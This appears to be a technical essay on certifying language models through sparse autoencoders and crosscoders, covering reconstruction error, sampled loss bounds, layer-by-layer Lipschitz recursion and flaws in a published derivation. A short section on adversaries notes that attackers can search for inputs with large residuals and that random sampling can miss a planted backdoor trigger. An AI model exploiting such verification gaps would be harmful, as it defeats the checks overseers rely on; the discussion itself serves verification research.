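For Qwen, the root-mean-square residual is 2% of the typical distance from the average activation, or 57% if we leave out the dominant direction. Leaving it out shrinks that distance but barely changes the residual, because the dominant direction contributes less than 0.3% of the squared error. A proof that uses an absolute $\varepsilon$ is therefore unaffected, but someone who reads "99.96% explained" will badly underestimate how large $\varepsilon$ is for an ordinary token.

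Activation norms have a very heavy tail. In tests on Qwen models, cut-offs at 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm each removed about 0.8% of activations, so nearly all the removed activations had norms more than 20 times the median. These activations contribute roughly three quarters or more of the total squared norm.

Qwen Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Qwen models, removed such activations during training but did not specify the cut-off. A sampled guarantee that uses the same filter covers only activations that pass it. In Llama-3.1-8B, extreme activations occur mainly at the first position, so a filter that drops only 0.8% of activations could still affect every text.

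The measured error also depends on the choice of space. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 normalize each activation before encoding it. The error outside the dominant direction is 1.03 times the overall figure in the normalized space, but 10.9 times in the original space. A proof has to state $\varepsilon$ in the space where $\varepsilon$ is used. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) divides each squared residual by the squared norm of its own activation before combining the ratios, so that a few huge activations don't dominate.

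Other figures measure the effect on the model's predictions. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai et al., 2026) reports "loss recovered", which is 100% if replacing the activation with its reconstruction leaves the model's loss unchanged and 0% if it raises the loss as much as setting the activation to zero. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, an SAE with about 16,000 features recovered 98.7% with 80 features active and 99.2% with 160. For the much smaller Pythia-160M, an SAE of another type with 163 active features recovered 91.0%.

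Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a web page on one of Google's public SAEs, lists an average norm of 149 for the activations at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and 138 for their reconstructions. The residual's average norm must therefore be at least 11, and is probably much larger, since the reconstructions also differ from the activations in direction.

These figures are all averages, and figures for the largest residuals are much scarcer. Choosing a better $u$ reduces the error only modestly. When Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with a slower search over the same dictionary, the unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5%. They also tested larger dictionaries while holding the number of active features fixed. In the middle layers they studied, the part of the residual that no linear function of the activation predicts stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew. If this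 trend continues, larger dictionaries alone will not bring $\varepsilon$ close to zero.

### Certifying a network through its SAE

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, bound the loss without using a radius. They form what they call a proxy by replacing the activation at one layer with its SAE reconstruction and running the remaining layers as usual. They aim to use the proxy's loss to derive an upper bound on the average loss of the original network $M$.

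The loss is the number of bits, $-\log_2$ of the probability that the network gives to the correct next token, averaged over a sequence. It has no upper limit, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply. Averaging every prediction with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary of $V$ tokens fixes this. The correct token then always has probability at least $1/(2V)$, which confines the loss to a range of width $\Delta = \log_2(1+V)$, about 17 bits for Llama-3-8B. However, the theorem then applies to the blended predictions rather than the network's own. If a network gave the correct token probability zero, its ordinary loss would be infinite, but its blended loss would be at most 18 bits.

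They first run a separate calibration sample and collect every feature that appears in it. The proxy may use only features from this pool. For $N$ independent test sequences, the theorem states that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$R(M) \le \hat R(h) + \hat\epsilon_{\text{loss}} + \Delta\,(\hat\eta + \gamma), \qquad \gamma = \frac{2\sqrt{\ln(3/\delta)} + \sqrt{\ln(6/\delta)}}{\sqrt{2N}}.$$

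Here $R(M)$ is the true average loss of the original network and $\hat R(h)$ is the proxy's average loss on the test sample. The term $\hat\epsilon_{\text{loss}}$ is the average absolute difference in loss between the original network and the proxy when the proxy is not restricted to the pool. The fraction of test inputs that need a feature from outside the pool is $\hat\eta$, and the loss on each such input can change by at most $\Delta$. The term $\gamma$ allows for sampling error and shrinks as $N$ grows. The proof applies the triangle inequality to the true averages, then Hoeffding's inequality to each of the three estimates, with failure probability $\delta/3$ for each.

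The tests covered three models on 32-token sequences from C4, a collection of web text, with 64 active features and 95% confidence. All figures are in bits, and smaller is better.

| Model and layer | Sequences | Measured loss of $M$ | Proxy loss | Direct bound on $M$ | Bound through the SAE | Uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 6 | 2,000 | 7.19 | 7.39 | 7.62 | 9.18 | 15.62 |
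| Gemma-2B, 12 | 3,008 | 5.94 | 6.41 | 6.34 | 8.34 | 17.97 |
| Llama-3-8B, 30 | 5,008 | 5.30 | 6.21 | 5.59 | 8.24 | 16.97 |

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call a bound non-vacuous if it is below the loss of a uniform guess. This is a weak standard, since a predictor that used only token frequencies would also meet it. They also derive a stricter version of the bound that holds for every feature pool of the same size at once. It gives 13.96, 16.91 and 16.46 bits, which for Gemma and Llama is only slightly below the loss of a uniform guess.

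The theorem certifies the original network, but computing $\hat\epsilon_{\text{loss}}$ requires the original network's loss on every test sequence. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to those same losses gives the direct bound in the table, which is much tighter and takes less work. Where the SAE raises the loss, the bound through the SAE also counts the increase twice, once in $\hat R(h)$ and again in $\hat\epsilon_{\text{loss}}$. For Llama at layer 30, this turns the measured loss of 5.30 into about 7.1 before any allowance for sampling. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that the direct bound is tighter. They use their bound to test whether the SAE preserves enough of the network's behavior to support a bound at all.

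On Llama-3-8B, the result depends strongly on the layer. With the SAE at layer 4, the proxy's loss is 15.7 bits, and its top prediction matches the original network's on 0.8% of tokens. The bound would still be 26.3 bits with unlimited test data. The bounds for layers 8, 12 and 16 would also stay above the loss of a uniform guess, while those for layers 20 to 30 could fall below it. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal tracked the discrepancy from block to block and found that errors from early layers grow quickly, while those from late layers start smaller and barely grow. In GPT-2 Small, the layer makes little difference.

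Some of the difficulty in Llama's early layers may come from the evaluation, which allowed the model's SAEs 64 active features instead of their usual 192. In tests of different limits at layer 30, higher limits made certification much easier.

Rare features also affect the bound. With a calibration sample of 0.28 million tokens, about 25% of the test inputs for Llama needed a feature from outside the pool, and the bound was 12.05 bits for 10,000 test sequences. With 2.24 million tokens, that share fell to 0.3% and the bound to 7.92 bits, although the proxy's loss hardly changed.

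Picking 32-token pieces uniformly at random from the whole dataset satisfies the independence assumption, even though neighboring pieces of a document are related. The distribution in the theorem is then C4 cut into short pieces. Extending the result to web text in general would require that neither the network nor the SAE had trained on the test data.

### Distribution shift and adversaries

All the sampled guarantees depend on $\mathcal D$. If no input is more than $r$ times as likely under a new distribution as under $\mathcal D$, the failure rate and the mean residual grow by at most a factor of $r$. With $r = 10$, for example, a failure rate of 0.03% becomes at most 0.3%. For text, we can rarely establish $r$. Documents in a language or format that $\mathcal D$ almost never produces could be thousands of times more common in use.

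Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal tested their certificate on corrupted text, keeping the feature pool from clean C4 and remeasuring everything else. With 15% of the tokens replaced at random, the bounds stayed below the uniform-guess baseline for all three models. On sequences of entirely random tokens, the bounds rose above it. If those tokens were uniformly random, no SAE could have prevented this, because no predictor can beat a uniform guess on them. The 15% test is more informative, but its bounds were also computed from a fresh sample of corrupted text, because the certificate for clean text doesn't cover corrupted text.

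A guarantee based on sampling is even less reliable when an adversary chooses the inputs. A failure rate of 0.03% allows 300 failures in a million ordinary requests, and an adversary has to find only one. Engels and colleagues found that a linear function of the activation predicts the size of the residual well, which suggests that an attacker can search for text that makes this function large. Ladner and Althoff used gradient search to find activations with large residuals close to ordinary activations, though they didn't have to find text that produces them. Bounds on the average residual or loss don't rule out such an attack either, because one input has almost no effect on an average over $\mathcal D$. The theorem about a finite dataset applies only if the adversary has to choose from that dataset.

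Sampling can also miss a failure that someone planted in the network. If a trigger phrase appears in one text in a million, a sample of 10,000 texts has about a 1% chance of including it.

### Whether a guarantee on a distribution is enough

The best argument for accepting such a guarantee is that the theorem is about an average. Covering the last 0.03% of inputs adds very little to a proof of 95% accuracy on $\mathcal D$. Requiring full coverage can make the bound useless for all the other inputs, because the worst-case radius has to cover vectors that no text produces. A sampled radius also needs no assumption about the shape of the tail, and the computation required doesn't grow with the number of possible inputs.

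The strongest objection is that once sampling is allowed, nobody needs an SAE to bound average performance. Running the network on 10,000 random inputs determines its accuracy to within 1.2 percentage points at 95% confidence, even if there are $2^{120}$ possible inputs. The brute-force baseline that a compact proof is supposed to beat is weaker because it counts every untested input as a failure. Compared with random sampling, understanding the network's mechanism adds almost nothing to a claim about the average. It could add most to claims about rare or adversarial inputs, but a sampled radius can't support those claims.

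This objection seems right for proofs whose only conclusion is an average. It is weaker against a conditional proof, which shows deterministically that some property of the output holds whenever $\|e\| \le \varepsilon$. Sampling then only estimates how often the condition holds. A deployed system can also measure $\|e\|$ on each input and reject the input if $\|e\|$ exceeds $\varepsilon$. The theorem applies to every accepted input, whatever distribution it came from, and an adversary who drives up the residual only gets the input rejected. This requires the theorem to hold for every activation within $\varepsilon$ of the reconstruction, so the proof still needs a worst-case argument for the later layers.

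## Carrying the bound from layer to layer

Later layers can enlarge the residual, and each adds its own error, so a proof about the network's output needs a new error radius after every layer. *Interactions between crosscoder features* computes these radii with a recursion that needs little more than the triangle inequality.

### One step, then all of them

Treat the network as a chain of functions $f^1, \dots, f^N$, so that $a^0 = x$ and $a^l = f^l(a^{l-1})$, and let $K^{(l)}$ be a Lipschitz constant of $f^l$. Suppose the proof already has a radius for layer $l-1$:

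$$\|a^{l-1} - W^{l-1}_{\text{dec}}\,u\| \le \varepsilon^{(l-1)}.$$

The next radius has to bound the distance between $a^l$, which the network computes from $a^{l-1}$, and $W^l_{\text{dec}}\,u$, which the crosscoder decodes from $u$. Both are close to a third vector, $f^l(W^{l-1}_{\text{dec}}\,u)$, the layer's output when its input is the reconstruction instead of the real activation. The triangle inequality gives

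$$\|a^l - W^l_{\text{dec}}\,u\| \ \le\ \underbrace{\|f^l(a^{l-1}) - f^l(W^{l-1}_{\text{dec}}\,u)\|}_{\text{at most } K^{(l)}\varepsilon^{(l-1)}} \ +\ \underbrace{\|f^l(W^{l-1}_{\text{dec}}\,u) - W^l_{\text{dec}}\,u\|}_{\text{transition error}}.$$

The Lipschitz constant applies on the left because the same function acts on two inputs at most $\varepsilon^{(l-1)}$ apart. The transition error contains no real activation, only $u$, the decoders and the layer's weights. If $\tau^{(l)}$ is an upper bound on it, the new radius is

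$$\varepsilon^{(l)} = K^{(l)}\,\varepsilon^{(l-1)} + \tau^{(l)}.$$

For three layers, substituting each radius into the next gives $\varepsilon^{(3)} = K^{(3)}K^{(2)}K^{(1)}\varepsilon^{(0)} + K^{(3)}K^{(2)}\tau^{(1)} + K^{(3)}\tau^{(2)} + \tau^{(3)}$, and for $N$ layers

$$\varepsilon^{(N)} = \Big(\prod_{l=1}^{N} K^{(l)}\Big)\,\varepsilon^{(0)} \;+\; \sum_{l=1}^{N} \tau^{(l)} \prod_{j=l+1}^{N} K^{(j)}.$$

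The formula multiplies each layer's error by the constants of all later layers. If the same constants hold for every input, the formula also holds on average over the dataset, with $\varepsilon^{(0)}$ and each $\tau^{(l)}$ replaced by their means.

The checker could find every transition error exactly by computing $f^l(W^{l-1}_{\text{dec}}\,u)$, but this takes as much computation as running layer $l$ on the real activation. Doing it for all layers and inputs would take at least as much computation as the brute-force proof and give a worse bound. The scheme saves computation only if the checker can bound the transition error with less computation than finding it exactly. In an MLP, it does this by treating each feature separately.

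### Why one check at the input is enough

Transition errors can reveal mistakes in $u$ that a residual measured only at the input misses, such as a mistake about a feature that the network first computes in layer 5. Suppose feature 3 means "features 1 and 2 are both present", and layer 5 represents it by adding a vector of length 4 to the activation. The crosscoder's decoders for layers 0 to 4 then assign feature 3 the zero vector, so a $u$ in which features 1 and 2 are active but feature 3 is wrongly missing passes the check at the input. At layer 5, $f^5(W^4_{\text{dec}}\,u)$ contains the vector of length 4 but $W^5_{\text{dec}}\,u$ does not, so the transition error is about 4 and the final bound is looser.

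The same holds if someone picks $u$ dishonestly, for example so that the decoded output $W^N_{\text{dec}}\,u$ equals the correct answer $y$ and the crosscoder's own loss is zero. The inequalities are true for every $u$, so if the network's real output is at distance 5 from $y$, the final radius must still be at least 5.

### Twelve layers

Let the initial radius and every transition error be 0.01, and let all 12 layers have the same constant $K$. With $K = 2$, the radius grows from 0.01 to 0.03, 0.07 and 0.15 in the first three layers, and it slightly more than doubles in each later layer.

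| $K$ | From the initial radius | From the transition errors | Final radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 1.1 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 1.3 | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 40.96 | 40.95 | 81.91 |

A radius of 82 is useless because, in 768 dimensions, two outputs of a standard normalization layer are at most 55.4 apart before learned scaling. A ball of radius 82 around one output therefore contains all the others.

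The value of $K$ also determines which layers need the most accurate features. With $K = 2$, the transition error of layer 1 contributes 20.48 to the final radius and that of layer 12 contributes 0.01, so halving the error in layer 1 would reduce the radius by 10.24, far more than eliminating the error in layer 12 would. With $K = 1.1$, layer 1 contributes less than three times as much as layer 12.

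### Constants for the simple components

For a linear map with matrix $W$, the smallest valid $K$ is the spectral norm $\|W\|$, the largest singular value of $W$. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, note that people usually estimate it by power iteration, which repeatedly applies the matrix and its transpose to a vector until the vector settles in the direction the matrix stretches most. A proof can't use this estimate directly, because the stretch along any one vector is at most the spectral norm, so an iteration that stops early returns a number slightly too small. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries, is a safe alternative, but for a 768-by-768 matrix it can be almost 28 times too large.

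ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives about 1.13 for GELU and 1.1 for Swish, two smooth alternatives to ReLU. It also gives 1/2 for softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, replacing the commonly cited 1, which is valid but larger than necessary.

When one function follows another, the Lipschitz constant of the combined function is at most the product of their constants. An MLP with input matrix $W_{\text{in}}$, a ReLU and output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ therefore has constant at most $\|W_{\text{out}}\|\,\|W_{\text{in}}\|$. This bound can be far too large, because it assumes that each matrix stretches the same direction the previous one stretched. For example, a map that triples a vector's first entry and divides its second by three has constant 3, and so does its inverse. The product is 9,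 but applying one map and then the other changes nothing, so the combined map has constant 1.

Most transformer components sit inside a skip connection, which adds the block's input $x$ to its output $\phi(x)$. If $\phi$ has constant $K_\phi$, then $x + \phi(x)$ has constant at most $1 + K_\phi$, so the case $K = 1.1$ in the table corresponds to blocks with constant 0.1. A transformer layer usually has two such blocks, one for attention and one for the MLP, so a 12-layer transformer needs 24 steps. With $K = 1.1$ and a transition error of 0.01 at each step, the radius is 0.98 after 24 steps, compared with 0.25 after 12.

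Since $1 + K_\phi$ is at least 1, a proof that uses this rule can never reduce the radius from one block to the next, even when the block itself shrinks distances. For example, if $\phi(x) = -x/2$, the block halves every distance, but the rule gives a factor of 1.5.

Skip connections also complicate the recursion. The crosscoder in *Interactions between crosscoder features* reads its model both before and after each normalization layer. The activation after an attention block depends on both of these points: the skip connection carries the unnormalized activation forward, and attention reads the normalized one. Each has its own radius, so the step becomes

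$$\varepsilon_{\text{after}} = \varepsilon_{\text{before}} + K_{\text{attention}}\,\varepsilon_{\text{normalized}} + \tau.$$

Luo and colleagues prove that multiplying the constants along each path from input to output and adding up the results gives a bound for any network without loops. A stack of 24 skip blocks has 16.8 million paths, but the sum factorizes into the product of the 24 terms $1 + K_\phi$. For a stack like this, factorizing saves computation but leaves the bound unchanged, although Luo and colleagues describe the factorized bound as significantly tighter than the sum over paths.

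### Normalization

LayerNorm, the most common normalization layer, subtracts the mean of an activation's entries and divides by their standard deviation $s(x)$, which measures their spread. A small constant $c$ prevents division by zero. The layer then multiplies each entry by a learned scale $\gamma_i$ and adds a learned shift. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) derives the stretch factor at a point $x$ before the learned scaling:

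$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{s(x)^2 + c}} \ \le\ \frac{1}{\sqrt{c}}.$$

With $c = 10^{-5}$, a common choice, the bound on the right is 316, far too large for the recursion. Without $c$ there is no bound, so *LipsFormer* (2023) replaces LayerNorm with a layer that centers the activation but does not divide by its spread. The bound also depends on where the small constant is added. *Understanding Optimization of Deep Learning via Jacobian Matrix and Lipschitz Constant* (2023) adds it to the sum of squared entries instead of their mean, which makes its bound $\sqrt n$ times larger for an activation with $n$ entries.

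A proof about an existing network needs a lower bound on the spread, and the reconstruction can provide one. Moving an activation by a distance $\varepsilon$ changes the standard deviation of its $n$ entries by at most $\varepsilon/\sqrt n$. Suppose a reconstruction with 768 entries has a spread of 0.5 and the error radius is 1. Then every activation in the ball has a spread of at least 0.46, and $K$ is at most 2.2 times the largest $|\gamma_i|$. If the reconstruction's spread were 0.02, the ball could contain an activation with no spread, and only the bound of 316 would remain.

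*Interactions between crosscoder features* does not work out this case. It suggests training networks without normalization layers as one way to avoid the problem, but the proof would then apply only to networks built without them.

### Attention

An attention head computes a weighted average of the activations $x_1, \dots, x_T$ at the $T$ positions in the text. The score of position $j$ for position $i$ is $x_i^\top A\,x_j$, where the matrix $A$ combines the head's learned query and key matrices. Softmax turns these scores into weights $P_{ij}$ that sum to 1 over $j$, and the output at position $i$ is $V\sum_j P_{ij}\,x_j$, where $V$ is another learned matrix.

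Kim and colleagues proved that this function has no global Lipschitz constant. Their argument is easiest to follow when activations are single numbers and $A = V = 1$. With three positions whose activations are 0, 10 and −10, all scores for the first position are 0, so the weights are equal and the output is 0. If the first activation changes to a tiny $\delta$, the scores become nearly 0, $10\delta$ and $-10\delta$, the weights shift toward the position with activation 10, and the output moves by about $67\delta$. If the other two activations are 100 and −100, it moves by about $6{,}667\delta$. The factor multiplying $\delta$ is the variance of the three activations plus 1/3, so it grows without limit as the activations spread out.

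Attention does have a finite Lipschitz constant on a bounded set of inputs, and *On the Regularity of Attention* (2021) relates that constant to the diameter of the set. Kim and colleagues also designed a form of attention that scores positions by distance instead of dot product and has a finite constant for all inputs of a given length. This design would help someone training a new model, but a proof about an existing network has to handle the attention that network already uses.

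Normalization supplies the bounded set: every activation that enters the head has norm at most some $R$, which depends only on the normalization layer's learned parameters. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, used this to bound the constant for masked attention, the kind in most language models, where a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions:

$$K \ \le\ \sqrt3\,\|V\|\,\sqrt{\|A\|^2R^4(T+1) + T}.$$

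The reconstructions must lie in the set as well, so a proof would have to enlarge $R$ by the error radius.

This bound is finite but very large. Castin and colleagues' measurements on pretrained GPT-2 and BERT imply that $\|A\|R^2$ is around 100 or more. With $\|A\|R^2 = 100$, $\|V\| = 1$ and 100 tokens, the formula gives 1,741 for one head, and a layer's bound is the sum of the bounds for its heads. For unmasked attention, where every position attends to every other, the bound for one head is 3,468. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) improves the unmasked bound to $\|V\|\sqrt T\,(1 + 2\|A\|R^2)$, which is 2,010 in this example.

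Better algebra alone can't make the constant small for the whole set. Castin and colleagues also proved that, for unmasked attention with $V$ the identity and weights of realistic size, some inputs in the set have a stretch factor of at least $\tfrac12\sqrt{T-1}$, which is about 5 for 100 tokens and 16 for 1,024. In BERT, the factor grew more slowly on real text, roughly as $T^{1/4}$, while inputs built to be difficult reached the worst-case rate of $\sqrt T$. In pretrained GPT-2, the factor could grow faster than $\sqrt T$ on real text, apparently because the size of the activations also changes with text length.

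A proof has to use smaller regions, such as the ball around one reconstruction, and take into account how the head distributes its attention there. Yudin and colleagues bound the stretch factor at a given input $X$, the matrix of all $T$ activations, by

$$\|V\|\Big(\|P\| + 2\,\|X\|^2\,\|A\|\,\max_i m_i\Big),$$

where $P$ is the matrix of attention weights and $m_i$ is the stretch factor of softmax at position $i$. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two largest weights at that position, $m_i$ is at most $p_1(1 - p_1 + p_2)$. It can reach 1/2 when two positions share all the attention equally. If one position receives 99% of the attention, $m_i$ is at most 0.02, and if 100 positions share it evenly, $m_i$ is 0.01. On a large image classifier with 196 positions, this bound was tighter than the earlier ones for all heads and layers.

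However, the bound applies at one input, and the recursion needs a constant for the whole ball. One can extend the bound by limiting how much the weights can change. If no score changes by more than $\delta$, each weight changes by a factor of at most $e^{2\delta}$. With $R = 20$ and $\|A\|R^2 = 100$, an error radius of 0.01 at every position changes the scores by at most 0.1 and the weights by at most 22%. With a radius of 0.1, a weight could grow more than sevenfold, and the attention pattern at the reconstruction would be a poor guide to the real one. The local bounds are therefore useful only while the radius is still small. Computing the attention pattern for every input also lengthens the proof.

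All these constants measure distance over the whole sequence. If each of 100 positions has an error radius of 0.01, the whole sequence can be off by up to $\sqrt{100} \times 0.01 = 0.1$, so converting from positions to sequences adds another factor of ten. *Interactions between crosscoder features* leaves sequences out of its derivation and does not yet have a complete proof for attention layers.

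### The step as a contract

In software verification, a contract for a module states what the module may assume about its input and what it must guarantee about its output. The recursion step fits this form. Let $U$ be a set of feature vectors, for example all vectors with at most $k$ active features whose strengths stay below some limit. Let $F$ be a rule that gives the next layer's features from the current ones. The contract for layer $l$ is

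$$u \in U \ \text{ and } \ \|a^{l-1} - W^{l-1}_{\text{dec}}\,u\| \le \varepsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad u' \in U' \ \text{ and } \ \|a^l - W^l_{\text{dec}}\,u'\| \le \varepsilon', \qquad u' = F(u).$$

With a crosscoder, $u' = u$ and $U' = U$. The derivation above proves the contract with $\varepsilon' = K\varepsilon + \tau$, where $\tau$ is the largest transition error over $U$. The constant $K$ has to hold only within $\varepsilon$ of the vectors that $U$ decodes to, so the scheme can handle attention and normalization even though their global constants are poor.

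The set $U$ is necessary because the transition error usually grows with the strength of the features. For example, a layer might compute $\text{ReLU}(2x)$ on single numbers, with one feature that decodes to $u$ before the layer and $1.9u$ after it. The layer maps the reconstruction $u$ to $2u$, so the transition error is $0.1u$. If $U$ contains strengths from 0 to 5, then $\tau = 0.5$, and since $K = 2$, an incoming radius of 0.1 becomes 0.7. If $U$ goes up to 50, then $\tau = 5$ and the new radius is 5.2, even for inputs where the feature is weak.

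Two contracts can be chained if the guarantee of one implies the assumption of the next. This requires the outgoing features to lie in the next layer's $U$ and the outgoing radius to be no larger than the next layer's $\varepsilon$. Different people or programs can then prove the contracts separately. If fine-tuning changes one layer, only that layer's contract needs a new proof, provided the new guarantee still implies the next layer's assumption.

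A larger $U$ makes the proof shorter but the bound looser. If $U$ contains a single feature vector, the contract is as tight as the method allows, but the checker needs a new contract for every token. If $U$ contains all feature vectors, one contract covers every token, but its $K$ and $\tau$ have to hold for the worst feature vector. As a compromise, a proof could group similar tokens and use one contract per group. *Interactions between crosscoder features* names clustering input tokens as a promising way to improve its bounds.

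### Why separate autoencoders leave a gap

If each layer has its own SAE, the feature vector $u^{l-1}$ at one layer and $u^l$ at the next belong to different dictionaries. The triangle inequality still holds, but the transition error becomes

$$\|f^l(W^{l-1}_{\text{dec}}\,u^{l-1}) - W^l_{\text{dec}}\,u^l\|,$$

and the proof needs to know which $u^l$ goes with which $u^{l-1}$. The SAE's encoder can't tell it cheaply. The encoder reads the real activation $a^l$, which the checker could get only by running the network. The checker could instead encode $f^l(W^{l-1}_{\text{dec}}\,u^{l-1})$, but computing that vector takes as much work as running the layer.

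Someone could also supply a separate feature vector for every layer, just as the crosscoder scheme supplies a single one. This would be sound, but a model read at 17 points would need 17 feature vectors per token. It also works badly with contracts that cover many inputs at once. Without a rule connecting the two layers' dictionaries, a bound over sets $U$ and $U'$ must include mismatched pairs, such as the features of a sentence about dogs at one layer and the features of one about taxes at the next. The largest transition error would then be about as large as the distance between the two activations.

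Separate SAEs would work if researchers could supply the rule $F$, which would have to give the features at each layer from those at the layer before, accurately and with little computation. An SAE doesn't provide this rule, because it describes the activations of one layer but not how they arise or what later layers do with them. *Interactions between crosscoder features* therefore calls a single set of features essential to its method. A crosscoder provides such a set, so $F$ is the identity.

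This choice doesn't explain how the network computes its features. In the example where layer 5 combines features 1 and 2 into feature 3, a correct $u$ lists all three from the start, but nothing in the crosscoder shows that the first two produce the third. If the checker ran layer 5 on the reconstruction, feature 3 would appear in the output. A calculation that considers one feature at a time would take less compute, but it would miss feature 3 because neither feature 1 nor feature 2 produces it alone, and $\tau^{(5)}$ would have to be large enough to cover the difference.

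## The further error from treating features separately

Suppose a crosscoder reconstructs every activation at every layer exactly. All the residuals are then zero, and so are the transition errors, because each layer maps one perfect reconstruction to the next. A compact proof would still end with a positive error radius. To save computation, the checker calculates a layer's effect on each feature separately and adds up the results, rather than computing the transition errors exactly. A nonlinear layer's output for a sum of features isn't the sum of its outputs for each feature, so this introduces a further error.

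Treating features separately can cause an error even in a single MLP neuron, which adds up its inputs and applies ReLU. Suppose feature A contributes 3 to the neuron's input, feature B contributes −2, and B is active only when A is. The neuron outputs 3 for A alone and 1 for both, so a crosscoder that decodes A to 3 and B to −2 after the layer is right on every input. But passing each feature through the neuron separately gives 3 for A and ReLU(−2) = 0 for B. When both are active, the total is therefore 3 instead of 1, an error of 2.

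Gross told Filan that running the features separately amounts to assuming that they interact only linearly. Running them separately saves work because there are fewer features than data points, but the proof still has to bound the error from this assumption.

### Splitting the transition error

For each feature $v$, *Interactions between crosscoder features* introduces a function $g^l_v(u_v)$ that stands for the feature's typical contribution to the activation at layer $l$. This function may depend on the feature's own strength $u_v$ but not on any other feature, and $g^l_v(0) = 0$. Subtracting these functions from the layer's output, adding them back and applying the triangle inequality gives

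$$\|f^l(W^{l-1}_{\text{dec}}u) - W^l_{\text{dec}}u\| \ \le\ \underbrace{\Big\|f^l(W^{l-1}_{\text{dec}}u) - \sum_v g^l_v(u_v)\Big\|}_{\text{interaction error}} \ +\ \sum_v \underbrace{\big\|g^l_v(u_v) - u_v W^l_{\text{dec}}\hat e_v\big\|}_{\text{single-feature error}},$$

where $W^l_{\text{dec}}\hat e_v$ is the direction of feature $v$ at layer $l$.

Single-feature errors take little computation to handle, because each depends only on the feature's strength. The checker can tabulate them in advance and look up the errors for each token's active features. These errors are rarely zero, because the decoded feature grows in proportion to its strength while $g^l_v$ is usually nonlinear. For example, a neuron with a bias of −1 outputs 0 when a feature contributes 1 and outputs 4 when it contributes 5. A line through the origin that matches the output at 5 gives 0.8 at 1, where the neuron outputs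 0.

The interaction error depends on all the active features at once, and a careful choice of $g^l_v$ can't remove this difficulty. If $g^l_v$ equals the decoded feature, all the single-feature errors are zero, but the interaction error is then the whole transition error.

The split can also make the bound much larger than the transition error. In the example with A and B, running each feature alone gives an interaction error of 2 and a single-feature error of 2 for B. These errors cancel, so the transition error is zero, but the triangle inequality adds their sizes and gives a bound of 4.

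### The error at one neuron

An MLP computes $W_{\text{out}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}z + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$ from its input $z$. When $z$ is a reconstruction, feature $v$ contributes

$$p_v = u_v\,\big(W_{\text{in}}W_{\text{dec}}\hat e_v\big)_k$$

to the input of neuron $k$. The dominant feature $d$ is the one with the largest $|p_v|$ at that neuron. Let $s = p_d + b$ be its contribution plus the neuron's bias, and let $r$ be the sum of all the other contributions. The neuron outputs $\text{ReLU}(s + r)$, and keeping only the dominant feature gives $\text{ReLU}(s)$. The slope of ReLU is never more than 1, so

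$$|\text{ReLU}(s + r) - \text{ReLU}(s)| \ \le\ |r| \ \le\ \sum_{v \ne d}|p_v|.$$

Suppose three features contribute 5, −2 and 1, and the bias is −1. Then $s = 4$ and $r = -1$. The neuron outputs 3, the dominant feature alone gives 4, and the error of 1 equals $|r|$. The sum on the right is 3. It is looser because it ignores the partial cancellation between −2 and 1, but it assigns each feature its own share of the error. Even $|r|$ can overstate the error. With contributions of −5, 2 and 1 and no bias, $|r|$ is 3, but the neuron outputs 0 with or without the two smaller features.

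These errors reach the layer's output through $W_{\text{out}}$. If $w_k$ is the column of $W_{\text{out}}$ that multiplies neuron $k$'s activation, the interaction error is at most $\sum_k \|w_k\|\,|r_k|$. The bound $\|W_{\text{out}}\|\,\|r\|$ also holds and is often smaller. For example, if there are 100 neurons whose columns are perpendicular and of length 1, and every $|r_k| = 1$, the first bound is 100 and the second is 10.

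*Interactions between crosscoder features* turns each feature's share into an interaction metric. When feature $i$ dominates neuron $k$, the interaction of another feature $j$ with it is

$$I(i,j) = \frac{\|w_k\|}{N^l}\,|p_j|.$$

The factor $N^l$ reflects the average size of the activations after the layer and makes layers comparable. A proof has to leave it out. The paper describes this quantity as the exact error from having several features present, but the neuron with the contribution of −5 shows that it is only an upper bound.

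The model in the paper's experiments probably uses GELU instead of ReLU. Its download page (roneneldan, *TinyStories-Instruct-33M*) tags it as a GPT-Neo model, and a Hugging Face configuration file for a model based on the closely related TinyStories-33M lists an approximation of GELU. The bound becomes $1.13\,|r|$ with the Lipschitz constant that Luo and colleagues give for exact GELU, but a proof would have to establish the constant for the approximation separately.

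### Errors in the published derivation

*Interactions between crosscoder features* arrives at the same metric, but its derivation does not hold as written. It expresses the neuron's output as $\sum_v \text{ReLU}(p_v + b)$, with a separate ReLU for each feature, whereas the neuron applies one ReLU to the sum of all the contributions and the bias. With contributions of 5, −2 and 1 and a bias of −1, the separate ReLUs add up to 4, but the neuron outputs 3.

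Treating features separately also counts the bias once per feature, which can make the bound too small. Leaving aside the output weights and output bias, the paper bounds the error at a neuron by $\big|\sum_{v\ne d}(p_v + b)\big|$. Suppose the contributions are 5, 1 and 1, and the bias is −1. The neuron outputs 6 and the dominant feature alone gives 4, so the error is 2. The paper's expression gives $|(1-1)+(1-1)| = 0$.

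The formula for $g^l_v$ has a similar problem. According to the accompanying text, feature $v$ should count only at neurons where it dominates, but the formula leaves $\text{ReLU}(b)$ at every other neuron. With 1,536 features and a bias of 0.1, the sum over features contains 1,535 unwanted copies of the bias, or 153.5 in total.

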